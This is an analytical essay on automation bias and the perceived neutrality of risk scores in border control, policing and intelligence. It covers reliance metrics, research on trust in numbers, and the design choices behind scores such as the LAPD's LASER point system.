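# Automation bias and the perceived objectivity of data analytics in security decision-making

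## What does it mean to defer to a risk score?

A risk score is a number or band that software computes from data about a person, place or object to estimate how likely a specified event is, such as a released prisoner reoffending or a traveller carrying undeclared goods. Police forces, border agencies, prisons, intelligence services and armed forces use such scores, along with face matches, alerts and machine-written summaries. Law enforcement was the most common application of artificial intelligence at the US Department of Homeland Security in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026).

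The software is usually a decision-support system, which gives an official a score, match, alert or recommendation and leaves the formal decision to the official. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) uses the common phrase "human-in-the-loop" for a decision-maker who can override the machine's recommendation. Much of the case for using these systems in high-stakes work depends on that person to catch the errors. The person can fail in two ways. Automation bias is relying on an automated output more than its reliability and the other available evidence warrant. Algorithm aversion is rejecting automated advice that the evidence gives good reason to follow. It is harder than it looks to distinguish either one from sensible use of a good tool.

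### From records to a decision

Suppose a traveller hands her passport to a border officer, and the officer's screen shows "8 out of 10" beside her name.

The score starts with records of the traveller's past crossings, a one-way ticket she bought two days before departure, and a customs seizure at an address she once gave. A model, which is a formula that analysts fitted to past travellers with and without undeclared goods in their bags, uses these records to estimate the probability that she is carrying such goods. The estimate is 0.041, or about 4 in 100. Few officers could do much with 0.041 at a busy desk, so the software converts it to a ten-point scale, on which 8 covers everything from 3 to 5 per cent. Another rule labels scores of 8, 9 and 10 "high" and gives them a red background. A third suggests referring travellers in that band to secondary inspection, where officers will question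 her and open her luggage. The officer at the desk makes a decision only after all these steps. People chose each step, including which records count and where red begins, but the officer sees only the 8, the colour and the suggestion.

A score of "8 out of 10" is easy to read as 80 per cent, but here it means about 4 per cent. An officer who misreads it has misjudged the case before deciding whether to trust the machine. Deferring to the number is also separate from deferring to the suggested action. An officer might accept that the risk is about 4 in 100 and still think it too low to justify making a passenger with a small child miss a connection.

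How much an 8 should count depends partly on two quantities that her screen does not show. The base rate is how common the predicted event is in the population the system scores. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases the system flags. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 travellers carry undeclared goods, and that the system flags 200 people, including 10 of those 50. The other 190 come from the 9,950 harmless travellers, so the false-positive rate is just under 2 per cent, yet 19 of every 20 people flagged carry no undeclared goods.

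US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) applies a risk score called the "Hurricane Score" to immigrants whose cases are still open (Fortune, 2024). The score, from 1 to 5, estimates how likely a person is to miss check-ins with ICE officers. Its inputs include the person's number of violations, time in the supervision programme and whether they have a travel document. The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer wrote that ICE officers consider the score "among other information". That description fits both an officer who gives the score a little weight and one who glances at the file and always does what the score suggests. A commentary in Lawfare argues that human review matters only if it works as a real check on the output.

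### Scores, lists, matches and prose

Officials receive other outputs besides a number next to a name, and the form of the output affects how anyone could check it.

The border system might, for instance, sort the day's arrivals by score and show the officer the top twenty names. A ranked list doesn't include probabilities. A traveller can reach the top on a quiet day with a score that would have put her in the middle on a busy one. The list also draws attention away from everyone further down.

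A match is a claim that two records, often photographs, belong to the same person. Brookings describes SmartLINK, an ICE app to which people in removal proceedings upload photographs so that facial recognition can confirm who they are. An alarm is a claim that something is present now, such as a knife in a bag. An official who doubts a match can at least look at both faces, and one who doubts an alarm can open the bag.

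Risk scores are harder to verify. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that being able to verify an answer helps people use machine advice well, and that most prediction tasks offer little chance to do so. The border officer can verify the score of 8 only by having the bags searched, but the score exists to ration those searches. Nobody can verify the Hurricane Score even by inspection, because the check-in it concerns has not happened yet.

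Written assessments are the newest form. FedScoop reported that the department's inventory lists a Palantir tool, ELITE, which uses generative AI to help enforcement officers extract information from records such as "rap sheets and warrants". In the invented case, the screen might show a short paragraph about the traveller's frequent trips and her link to an earlier seizure. The officer can check each sentence against the file if she has time, but she will find it much harder to notice an omission, such as the fact that the seizure concerned a previous tenant. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) observe in *What is Human in Judgment?* that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs, with no obvious failure to alert the user.

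### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

The term "automation bias" comes from aviation research of the 1990s by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. With colleagues, they had pilots of "glass cockpits", which have electronic screens instead of dials, fly scenarios that allowed for automation-related errors. They used the term for errors that result when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", relying on the cue instead of carefully checking other information.

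*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA's Ames Research Center on four years of this work, described the two kinds of error that researchers still use to organise the field. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. A commission error is acting on a wrong automated output, either without checking it against other information or despite contradictory information. The border officer commits an omission error if she waves through a man with a score of 2 and overlooks the fresh glue along the lining of his suitcase. She commits a commission error if she sends the woman with the 8 to inspection even though the date of birth on the screen shows that the seizure record belongs to someone else.

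The original concept of automation bias owed much to its laboratory setting, as one of Skitka's tasks shows. Participants watched gauges on a simulated flight display while an automated aid prompted them about events. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate but the aid was not. The aid failed to give a needed prompt six times, and six other times it gave an instruction that the other instruments contradicted. Anyone who relied on the aid on those occasions was plainly wrong, because the accurate gauges were on the same screen. A border officer using a risk score has no perfectly accurate source to check it against. Her other evidence is a passport, a few answers and her impression of the traveller, and any of these can mislead her too. To say that she relied on the score too much, one has to know how good both the score and her other evidence are.

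Automation bias can also occur with systems that people would not now call AI. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, count the UK Post Office scandal as a case of it. A faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, and its users accepted its errors despite substantial evidence to the contrary.

Kahn and colleagues argue that less automation bias does not necessarily make someone more averse to algorithms, since a person free of the bias may simply use the tool as its designers intended. But they hold that strong automation bias rules out aversion. That seems right for a person's general disposition, though less so from case to case. An officer could follow every 8 beside a young man's name and dismiss every 8 beside an elderly couple's, showing both automation bias and algorithm aversion in one shift. Researchers use the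 term selective adherence for following advice more readily when it fits one's existing beliefs or stereotypes.

All of these are failures of calibrated reliance, which means following automated advice as far as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. A system may do well on frequent flyers, about whom the agency holds years of data, and badly on people making their first trip. A calibrated officer who knew this would give a score of 8 more weight for a frequent flyer than for a first-time traveller.

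### Four outcomes

Reduce the advice to a plain choice between inspecting a traveller and letting her through, and suppose that somebody later learns what was in her bags. The advice was then right or wrong, and the officer either followed it or overrode it. (An override is a human decision that departs from the automated output.)

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer overrides the advice |
|---|---|---|
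| **Advice is right** | Correct adherence: the traveller goes to inspection, and colleagues find undeclared goods | Wrong override: the officer lets the traveller through, and the goods enter the country |
| **Advice is wrong** | Wrong adherence: colleagues search an innocent traveller | Correct override: the officer sees that the seizure record belongs to someone else and lets the traveller go |

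These names follow Schoeffer and colleagues, with small changes of wording. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) use the terms "detrimental adherence", "corrective overriding" and "detrimental overriding". Many others call wrong adherence "over-reliance" and wrong overrides "under-reliance". Omission and commission errors both count as wrong adherence if we treat the absence of an alert as advice to do nothing.

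The table also gives a way to work out what the officer contributes. The machine alone would have been right wherever she correctly adhered and wherever she wrongly overrode it. The final decisions are right wherever she correctly adhered and wherever she correctly overrode it. Subtracting one from the other leaves:

*change in accuracy due to the officer = correct overrides − wrong overrides*

Whether an officer defers to a risk score does not depend on how often she agrees with it. Two officers might each handle 100 travellers with a system whose advice is right 80 times. If both follow the advice in 90 cases, both have an agreement rate (the share of cases in which the final human decision matches the automated output) of 90 per cent. If the first officer's ten overrides are all of wrong advice, she makes 90 correct decisions. If the second overrides only right advice, she makes 70, fewer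 than the 80 she would have made by always following the system.

The word "right" is problematic, however. Of every 100 travellers with an estimated risk of 4 per cent, about 96 will have nothing in their bags. If an officer refers them all, the table will record about 96 wrong adherences, even though she may have done nothing unreasonable. Fok and Weld call this scoring "outcome-graded" and object that identical cases can get opposite scores. If two loan applicants have the same file and the same machine advice, but one repays and the other defaults, following the advice counts as appropriate for only one of them. Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, by which a person should accept the advice when she can expect the machine to do better than she would, whatever the outcome.

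This is the better standard for judging an official, and it is closer to what "warranted" means in the definition of automation bias. Following the machine once when it was wrong therefore proves little. But the standard is hard to apply, because it requires estimating how accurate the machine and the officer each are on similar cases, and it needs some account of the stakes. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures mistakes by the loss they cause, so an error can count for less when the machine and the officer were almost equally likely to be right than when the machine was clearly more reliable.

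### Agreement, reliance and bias

Suppose the officer noticed that the traveller's account of her trip did not match her ticket, and decided to refer her before looking at the screen. When the 8 appeared, the officer agreed with it, but it did not affect her decision. If she was instead about to stamp the passport and changed her mind when she saw the 8, she relied on the score. Whether she was also biased towards it depends on how good the score was and what other evidence she had.

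Guo and colleagues turn the distinction between agreement and reliance into a formula. They define the level of reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the machine's recommendation, given that it differs from her own:

*reliance = Pr(final decision = machine's recommendation | machine's recommendation ≠ own prior view)*

Reliance on a risk score is undefined when the score and the person's own judgment agree. Over-reliance means relying on the score more than an ideally rational decision-maker would with the same information, and under-reliance means relying on it less.

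An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. An officer assesses 100 travellers. Her own view matches the machine's advice for 70 of them, and she keeps to it. For the other 30, she follows the machine 24 times. Her agreement rate is therefore 94 per cent, while her reliance is 24 out of 30, or 80 per cent. If a rational officer would have followed the machine in 15 of the 30 disagreements, she over-relies on it. If the machine is so much better than she is that a rational officer would have followed it in 27, she under-relies, even though her 94 per cent agreement rate looks like rubber-stamping to an outsider. An officer can also follow the machine as often as she should but in the wrong cases, which Guo and colleagues count separately as "discrimination loss".

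Some researchers count reliance even when the person and the machine agreed from the start. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) sets out all eight combinations of own view, advice and final decision, each right or wrong, and compares how different schools of research label them. When the person and the machine start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, one school calls this over-reliance, another calls it "detrimental reliance", and a third does not classify it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also leaves this case unclassified, naming only the four outcomes in which the first decision and the advice conflict. That seems sounder, because if an officer would have made the same mistake without the machine, her decision provides no evidence about the machine's influence on her.

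Schoeffer and colleagues treat trust as an attitude towards the system as a whole, which may affect reliance but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. An officer who thinks the score is worthless may still follow it because the queue is long.

To measure how much people rely on advice, a researcher needs to know what they thought before they saw it. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants made a first decision, saw the advice and could then revise their decision. Working officials often see the score at the outset and never form an independent view to record. A researcher can then use an agency's logs to calculate how often decisions matched the score, but not how many of those matches the score caused.

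## Why do officials take a number for neutral knowledge?

An officer can believe that a risk score is usually right without believing that it is neutral, meaning that nobody's opinions or interests shaped it. A traveller's score is not neutral in the way her height is, because people chose which records count towards it and where "high" begins. Historians, media scholars and psychologists have offered several reasons why someone might still believe it is neutral, though the evidence for them is uneven. Some concern how an agency under attack can use numbers, and others concern how a person responds to a figure on a screen.

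### Numbers as protection

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to quantification mainly when outsiders distrust them. A respected expert can expect people to accept an opinion, but an official whom legislators or rival agencies suspect of favouritism does better with a calculation, because a decision that follows from a rule looks as if nobody in particular made it.

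Porter's main American case is the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences. Congress wanted proof that each project's benefits would exceed its costs, and railways, power companies and other federal agencies attacked the Corps's figures. The Corps responded with ever more detailed and uniform rules for cost-benefit analysis. French state engineers were at least as skilled at calculation, but their standing was secure and they could still depart from the result. British actuaries told a parliamentary committee in the 1850s that no fixed rule could replace an actuary's judgement. All three professions were good at arithmetic, and the one with the most powerful critics bound itself to the strictest rules. This is what one would expect if Porter is right, though three professions are a small sample and none of them did police work.

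British protest policing offers a partial parallel. Dencik, Hintz and Carey (2017), in *Prediction, pre-emption and limits to dissent*, interviewed five senior police officers, one of whom had led the national unit for "domestic extremism". The unit began to use social media data regularly in 2012, after the London riots and criticism of its other ways of gathering intelligence. Its former head said that police who want legitimacy must gather information in ways that the public will find "not unreasonable". The unit was clearly under outside pressure, but part of its protection from criticism came from the posts being public, which has little to do with calculation. The police also still claimed to exercise "professional judgement" alongside the software.

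Intelligence agencies have often avoided numbers altogether. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) quotes a 2015 memorandum in which the US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages". This might fit Porter's account, since secrecy spares such agencies much of the scrutiny that dam builders face. But agencies may also prefer words because they are easier to reinterpret after events go wrong, a practice known as "elastic redefinition". An analyst who wrote "80 per cent" has less room to do this than one who wrote "likely", and the figure is her own judgement. So a number seems to protect an official only if a rule or a machine produced it, as with the border officer who follows the 8 and can point to the system.

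Porter's account explains why agencies want figures, but it doesn't show that officials believe them. An officer might privately think the system is rubbish and follow the 8 only because ignoring it would be hard to defend to her superiors.

Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison address this belief more directly in *Objectivity* (2007), a history of scientific images. They use the term "mechanical objectivity" for an ideal that spread among scientists in the nineteenth century, that knowledge should be produced by following rules and without personal judgement. One of their examples is the British physicist Arthur Worthington, who spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops as he saw them in a brief flash of light. He had unknowingly drawn the splashes as more symmetrical than they were, as his photographs showed in 1894.

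The camera corrected for the observer's preference for a perfect form, but Worthington still chose the liquid, the height of the fall and the moment of exposure. Daston and Galison also show that scientists themselves recognised the ideal's limits. By the twentieth century, atlas makers were telling readers that nobody could interpret X-rays or brain-wave traces without trained judgement.

A risk score, like a photograph, is appealing partly because a machine produces it. An officer may dislike a traveller's accent or want to clear the queue before her break, but neither affects the formula. This is a real advantage, but she would be wrong to conclude that because her own prejudices didn't affect the score, nobody else's choices did.

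### Data that "speak for themselves"

Another explanation is that people trust large data sets because of their size. In 2008 Chris Anderson, then editor of the magazine *Wired*, claimed that with enough data the numbers speak for themselves. The researchers danah boyd and Kate Crawford disputed this in *Critical Questions for Big Data* (2012). They described big data as partly a mythology, a widespread belief that large data sets give access to a higher kind of knowledge, with an aura of truth and objectivity. They replied that somebody always decides what to record and what to discard as an error. A very large data set can also be a poor sample. Even a collection of every post on Twitter would not show what everybody thinks, since most people never post there, some users have several accounts, and software runs other accounts.

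More data reduces random error, which comes from chance, but not systematic error, which comes from how the data was collected. Suppose that 0.5 per cent of all travellers carry undeclared goods, but officers search only people who look suspicious to them and find goods on 5 per cent of those. After 1,000 searches, an analyst who takes 5 per cent as the figure for all travellers has a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. After 100,000 searches, the margin falls to about 0.14 points, but the estimate is still ten times too high because officers searched only people who looked suspicious.

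An official who sees only the second margin has some reason to be impressed by it. The margin is correct for the people whom officers chose to search, but it is a mistake to apply it to everyone else. The criticism by boyd and Crawford is sound on this point, but it concerns how people ought to treat data. Finding out whether security officials really think that data interpret themselves requires evidence from the officials.

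### Equations and machines as cues

Psychologists have looked for more immediate causes in how information appears to readers. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, tested whether a meaningless equation makes research look better. He had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that his new colleagues were too much in awe of mathematics.

He recruited 200 American adults through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All reported a master's degree or a doctorate and some experience of reading research. Each person read two abstracts from published papers, one about food-sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. He added a sentence to one of the two, chosen at random, about "a mathematical model" of "sequential effects", with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times. Neither original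 abstract mentioned sequential effects. Participants then rated the quality of the research from 0 to 100.

The abstract with the equation scored 4.7 points higher on average. The advantage was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social science, and 13.9 among those from other fields such as education. The 69 people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology rated the abstract with the equation 1.3 points lower, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The most experienced readers, who had read over 100 research reports, favoured the equation at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100.

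The effect was modest. The differences between each person's two ratings had a standard deviation of 21 points, and the average difference was less than a quarter of that. Eriksson suspected that some readers lacked the mathematical training to judge the equation, but he did not test that. He also did not ask readers whether the research was neutral. The border officer sees only an 8, not an equation, so the experiment suggests at most that people may give credit for technical work they cannot check.

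A related idea is the "machine heuristic", a term S. Shyam Sundar, a communication researcher at Penn State, uses for the rule of thumb that machines are more secure and trustworthy than humans. Sundar and Kim (2019), in *Machine Heuristic*, had 160 people make an airline reservation with either a machine agent or a human one. People were more willing to give their credit card details to the machine. Those who already believed more strongly in the rule of thumb were more willing to disclose their details to the machine, but not to the human. This is better evidence than a simple preference for machines would have been, because it links the behaviour to the belief that supposedly causes it.

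Still, trusting a machine with a card number differs from trusting its assessment of a stranger. Someone may reasonably think that a booking program won't gossip or make its own purchases with her card. In Penn State's account of the work, Sundar warned that the people who develop and run the computers could exploit this faith to extract personal information. The same confusion is possible with a risk score, since the software has no grudge against the traveller but the people who designed it or the agency that uses it might.

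Two later studies bear more directly on neutrality. Yang and Sundar (2024), in *Machine heuristic*, developed a seven-item scale for measuring how strongly a person holds the belief. They found that the labels for machines that go into it include "fair", "expert" and "efficient", but also "rigid". Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, asked 233 people to rate a short factual post for objectivity, bias and accuracy. The post appeared in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot, and its claim was either accurate or inaccurate.

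People who believed more strongly in the machine heuristic rated the post as more objective and less biased. But across the whole sample, ratings did not differ significantly between the bot and the journalist. If a machine label were enough to make a claim look neutral, the bot should have scored better. Jung and colleagues found a difference between the two only among strong believers, in an analysis they ran after the main one, so that result needs to be replicated. The link between belief and ratings might also exist because trusting people rate everything more favorably.

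Knowing that a judgement comes from a machine can also make people trust it less. *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI* (2024) looked at software that moderates online content and found that some users assume machines are accurate, while others assume they cannot make nuanced judgements. Users who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive towards machines. This resembles Porter's argument, except that the distrust is an individual user's rather than Congress's. It suggests that an officer's faith in a score may depend more on how much she trusts her colleagues than on the score itself.

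### What security officials say

None of those experiments involved police or intelligence staff. Chan and Bennett Moses (2016), in *Making Sense of Big Data for Security*, report 31 interviews with 38 people in Australia. Half worked for operational agencies such as police and intelligence services, 12 worked for policy, oversight or similar bodies, and 7 were technologists. The operational interviewees were mostly managers, and more than half of the security staff were not using big data at the time. The interviews therefore record hopes and worries about big data more than experience of using it.

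Some participants' hopes were close to what boyd and Crawford had criticised. A participant from a policy organisation said that with complete data the analysis avoids "the risk of modelling" and becomes "observed fact". This is the study's clearest expression of the belief in neutral data, but it is one person's view. An operational official who had seen IBM's Watson, a question-answering system, thought that more data in such an engine would give "better surety" about one's judgements. Five of the technologists dismissed "big data" as a marketing term.

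Many others had doubts. One technologist recalled that in their company's first years of counter-terrorism work, the most requested feature was some version of a "find terrorist" button. The technologist thought such a button was unrealistic and undesirable, and worried that software firms would encourage agencies to believe in it. Several operational staff wanted software to sort and suggest, and a person to make the decision. One of them said "Not in my lifetime" when asked about relying on a computer to understand someone's intent.

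Misplaced trust in technology was among the risks that interviewees mentioned most, along with privacy and the misuse of data. Operational staff and technologists were the main groups to raise it, while people from policy organisations hardly mentioned it. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but this pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which officers trust computers out of naivety.

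What they use data for may help explain this. Operational staff mostly wanted to investigate particular people, and one said that data without names had no value. An investigator who gets a name from a database can check it by other means, so she may treat it as a lead and never need to ask whether it is neutral. An officer who gets a ready-made score at a busy desk has less opportunity to check it.

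Numbers can expose officials to blame as well as protect them. One operational participant in the interviews feared that an agency could become "liable in the public sphere" if it had known about a risk from its data and done nothing. Data that would justify a search can be used as evidence against an agency that decided not to search. An official in that position has a motive to follow a high score whether or not she believes it.

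### Do numerical probabilities create false confidence?

Intelligence officials who avoid percentages often say that precise figures would mislead their readers. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate stated that numerical ratings "would imply more rigor than we intend". Friedman and colleagues call this the "illusions of rigor" argument, and they tested it on 407 national security officials enrolled in two American military education programmes. Most were senior military officers, and the rest included civilians from intelligence agencies and the State Department. The study separates how officials react to numbers that others give them from how well they judge when they must supply the numbers themselves, two questions that people usually conflate.

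At the National War College, 208 officials read invented proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Some, chosen at random, read probabilities in words, and the others read them as percentages. In one version of the hostage case, for instance, it was either "likely" or 65 per cent probable that the hostages were in a certain compound. The officials rated their support for acting and their support for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

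Officials were more willing to wait when they read percentages than when they read words, and their average support for action was 0.10 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. If percentages created an illusion of rigour, they should have made officials keener to act and less inclined to wait. A second group of 199 officials, at Air University, read only the hostage case. With percentages, their support for the raid fell from 5.33 to 4.52, and their support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. A much larger sample of online participants was also more cautious with percentages.

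These results do not establish that numbers make officials careful. The second group read the hostage case, which had also produced the largest drop among the War College officials, who showed no drop for the aid proposal. The wording may also have contributed. The verbal version called civilian casualties "possible, though unlikely", while the numerical version gave a 35 per cent chance. When Friedman and colleagues rescored their other experiment using an older review of how people interpret such terms, they used a value of 16 per cent for "unlikely". Officials who read the percentages may therefore have thought civilian casualties were more likely than those who read the verbal version did.

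Officials can also do arithmetic with percentages, which they cannot do with "likely" and "very likely". If there is a 65 per cent chance that the hostages are there, and an 80 per cent chance of bringing them out alive if they are, the chance of a successful rescue is 52 per cent. Caution that came from this calculation would be a benefit of using numbers, but Friedman and colleagues leave open whether the caution reflects better thinking about risk or a dislike of decisions based on figures.

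Either way, the results are strong evidence against the claim that a percentage by itself makes officials overconfident. They are weaker evidence against the same claim about a machine's risk score, because both versions of the hostage case attributed the estimates to human analysts and warned that they were subjective and based on incomplete information. The border officer's screen has no such warning, and its score of 8 comes from software.

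**Producing numbers.** The War College officials also answered 35 questions about world affairs, such as the chance that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and some chose from seven phrases, which ran from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers converted the answers to a common scale and graded them with the Brier score, which is the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth:

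*Brier score = (p − x)²*

Here *p* is the probability and *x* is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. A lower score is better. Someone who gives 90 per cent to a false statement scores 0.81, and someone who gives it 70 per cent scores 0.49, so a more confident mistake gets a much worse score.

Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 per cent worse than those who used phrases, seemingly because they were too certain. Their answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 per cent, against 19 for the phrase group, and the gap in accuracy came from these more extreme answers. The gap was concentrated among the weakest performers. Among officials who did better than the median, the two groups did not differ significantly.

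Part of this gap may be an artefact of the scale. A person who wants to express near-certainty can type 99, but the top phrase covered everything above about 86 per cent. When the researchers scored the phrases according to how people usually understand them, the gap shrank to 6 per cent but remained statistically significant.

Overconfidence doesn't depend on using percentages. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials of more than forty NATO allies and partners. Statements they thought had a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 58 per cent of the time. Officials showed similar biases whether they answered in numbers or in words. So a commander may interpret an analyst's "90 per cent" sensibly and still end up too confident, because the analyst was.

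### The trust that formulas have earned

Some of the trust people place in numbers is deserved, and the evidence for this is older and much more extensive than the evidence for the machine heuristic.

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared a formula's predictions with those of trained people, on outcomes such as success in training or whether a parolee would reoffend. In nearly all of them, the formula did at least as well as the trained people. William Grove and colleagues (2000) later pooled 136 such studies in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, mostly from medicine, psychology and education. The formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas were clearly better in a third to just under half of the studies, and the human judges were clearly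 better in 6 to 16 per cent. In the rest, the two did about equally well.

One reason is that people are inconsistent. An expert may reach different conclusions from the same file on different days, while a formula won't. People also give weight to vivid details that predict very little. Meehl did allow for exceptions. In his famous example, a formula may correctly predict that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore it. However, experts tend to find such exceptions too often.

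Friedman's results show that security officials have no special immunity from poor judgement, but he did not test whether a formula would do better at the same tasks. His surveys measured quick, intuitive answers, which can differ considerably from the judgements in finished intelligence reports that colleagues have reviewed. He cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes in which 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit turned out to be underconfident.

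This evidence strongly supports giving real weight to a well-tested score, but gives much weaker support for trusting whatever score is on the screen. An officer can give a well-tested score that weight without being under any illusion about it. Grove and colleagues compared human judges with formulas whose predictions had been checked against outcomes. A border agency that has never tested its system on its own travellers cannot rely on those results to show that it works. Formulas for rare events are also harder to build and test, since an agency with only a handful of known terrorists in its files has few outcomes to work with.

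### Consistency, accuracy and neutrality

Even a well-tested formula is trustworthy only in certain respects. Consistency, the virtue associated with mechanical objectivity, means that the same inputs always give the same output. Software is consistent almost by definition. But a consistent rule can still be worthless, such as one that gives an 8 to every traveller whose surname begins with M.

Accuracy, which Meehl and Grove measured, is the degree to which outputs match what happens. A neutral score would favour no group over another and would not depend on anyone's contestable choices about what to look for. A system can be consistent and accurate and still be far from neutral.

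Suppose that 1,000 students and 1,000 business travellers arrive at the border, and that 100 people in each group carry undeclared goods. The system flags 200 students, including all 100 who carry goods, and no business travellers. Officers will therefore search 100 harmless students and let 100 business travellers through with undeclared goods. The system is right about 900 people in each group, so its accuracy is 90 per cent for both. It would also flag the same 200 students if the agency ran the same records through it again. Yet its false-positive rate is about 11 per cent for students and zero for business travellers, although the two groups carry goods equally often.

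An officer who knows only that the system is "90 per cent accurate" cannot see this. She may rightly be sceptical about the remaining 10 per cent without wondering which people it includes. The Australian interviews hint at the same gap. Misplaced trust in technology was a common worry, but Chan and Bennett Moses found that only one of the 38 participants named discrimination as a risk. Some did mention minorities among the people whom big data might expose to harm.

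Better accuracy would reduce the unfairness in this example, since a system that made no mistakes could not distribute them unequally. But even that system would not be neutral, because somebody chose to score passengers for undeclared goods when they could have chosen to score companies for false freight declarations. Perfect predictions of what is in people's suitcases would not show whether suitcases were the right place to look.

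## Which human choices does a risk score contain?

Before building a risk score, someone has to decide which event it should predict. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a company that wants software to pick out good employees from job applications. If the company defines a good employee as one who is rarely late, the software will give lower scores to people with long journeys to work. Where immigrants tend to live further out, this will include them, even if they do the job better than anyone else.

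Police scores involve the same kind of decision. *Layered Opacity*, a critical account by Winters, a lawyer at the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, describes the "Strategic Subject List" used by Chicago's police. The list ranked people by their probability of being a "party to violence", which meant either the victim or the alleged offender in a shooting or murder. Its variables included how often someone had been shot, as well as arrests for violence, drugs and weapons. An officer could not tell from the rank alone whether a person was likely to be shot and needed protection, or was likely to shoot someone and might need watching. Officers nevertheless began to cite the scores in arrest reports to help justify arrests.

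### Arrests in place of crimes

Once an agency has chosen an event, it needs records of when that event happened. No police force has a record of every crime, so analysts use a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for the one they care about. Arrests are a common proxy for crimes, and Winters complains that predictive policing tools blur the difference between the two.

Recorded crime can fall far short of actual crime. *Big Data Surveillance* (Brayne, 2017) cites estimates that between 17 and 68 per cent of crimes go unreported, depending on the offence. The gaps also follow patterns. Police are more likely to see crimes that happen in public, people who distrust the police report fewer crimes, and American police have concentrated on black neighbourhoods more than rates of crime and drug use there would explain.

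Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 100 of whom carry illegal drugs. Police patrol the first more heavily and arrest 30 people there and 10 in the second. A model fitted to these arrests will give residents an average risk of 3 per cent in the first neighbourhood and 1 per cent in the second. If the patrols stay the same next year, the arrests will match both predictions, and the analysts may conclude that the model works. It does forecast arrests correctly, but its scores understate the rate of drug carrying, which is 10 per cent in both neighbourhoods, and make it look three times as high in the first as in the second.

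Past decisions can also serve as the proxy. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applicants, using old admission files as examples of good choices. The program discriminated against women and people from immigrant backgrounds, apparently because the staff who made those choices had done so.

### The Los Angeles point system

Brayne, a sociologist, spent two and a half years studying the Los Angeles Police Department, interviewing and observing 75 people. One of the programmes she followed was Operation LASER, which began in 2011 and gave points to people whom analysts considered likely to be "chronic offenders". Analysts read arrest reports, criminal histories and the cards that officers fill in after stopping someone, then added up the points without any machine learning.

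The department changed two of the items in 2017:

| Item | Points at the start | After the 2017 change |
|---|---|---|
| Gang membership | 5 | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 | 5 |
| Guns | 5 for any prior arrest with a handgun | 5 for each incident involving a gun in the last two years |
| Violent crime | 5 for any on the person's record | 5 for each arrest in the last two years |
| Police contacts | 1 for each | 1 for each |

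These weights amount to claims about how much each factor adds to a person's risk. The original list gave being on probation, for any offence, the same weight as an arrest with a handgun or five contacts with the police. The four yes-or-no items could add at most 20 points, but contacts had no upper limit, so someone whom officers stopped 20 times could score as high as someone with all four. The 2017 change gave a man with three recent arrests for violence 15 points instead of 5, although he had done nothing new.

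Analysts then ranked people by their point totals, and the top twelve in each of the department's geographic Areas went on its list. So a violent Area and a quiet one would each have twelve chronic offenders. The recommended responses included a warning letter, a check for outstanding warrants and a visit to the person's home. Officers also told Brayne about undercover units that watched some of the people with the most points.

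Contacts were the item that police controlled. An officer told Brayne that the team needed something to "pull them apart" when deciding who was worst, so it mattered to fill in a card on someone every day instead of waiting two weeks. When Brayne asked why police stopped people with high totals, an officer gave the example of a man stopped one day for jaywalking and the next for not using his turn signal, and said, "So that's two points".

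In a hypothetical case, two men in the same Area are on probation and have an old handgun arrest. Each has 10 points, one short of the 11 needed to make the list. An officer stops one of them for jaywalking, which gives him his eleventh point. His photograph and address go on a bulletin for patrol officers, who start to look out for him. They stop him six times over the following year, mostly for trivial reasons, and he rises to 17 points, while the other man still has 10. Neither has committed a serious crime, but anyone comparing their totals would think the first had become much more dangerous. The cards also record whoever was with him when officers stopped him, so his friends enter the database too.

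Contacts might still help predict risk. The officer who described the jaywalking stop argued that they show who is active on the streets, and a man whom police keep meeting at night near shootings may be at more risk of involvement in one. But once officers know his score, his new contacts partly measure the effect of the score. To separate that effect from his risk, an analyst could count only stops made before he joined the list or by officers who had not seen the bulletin.

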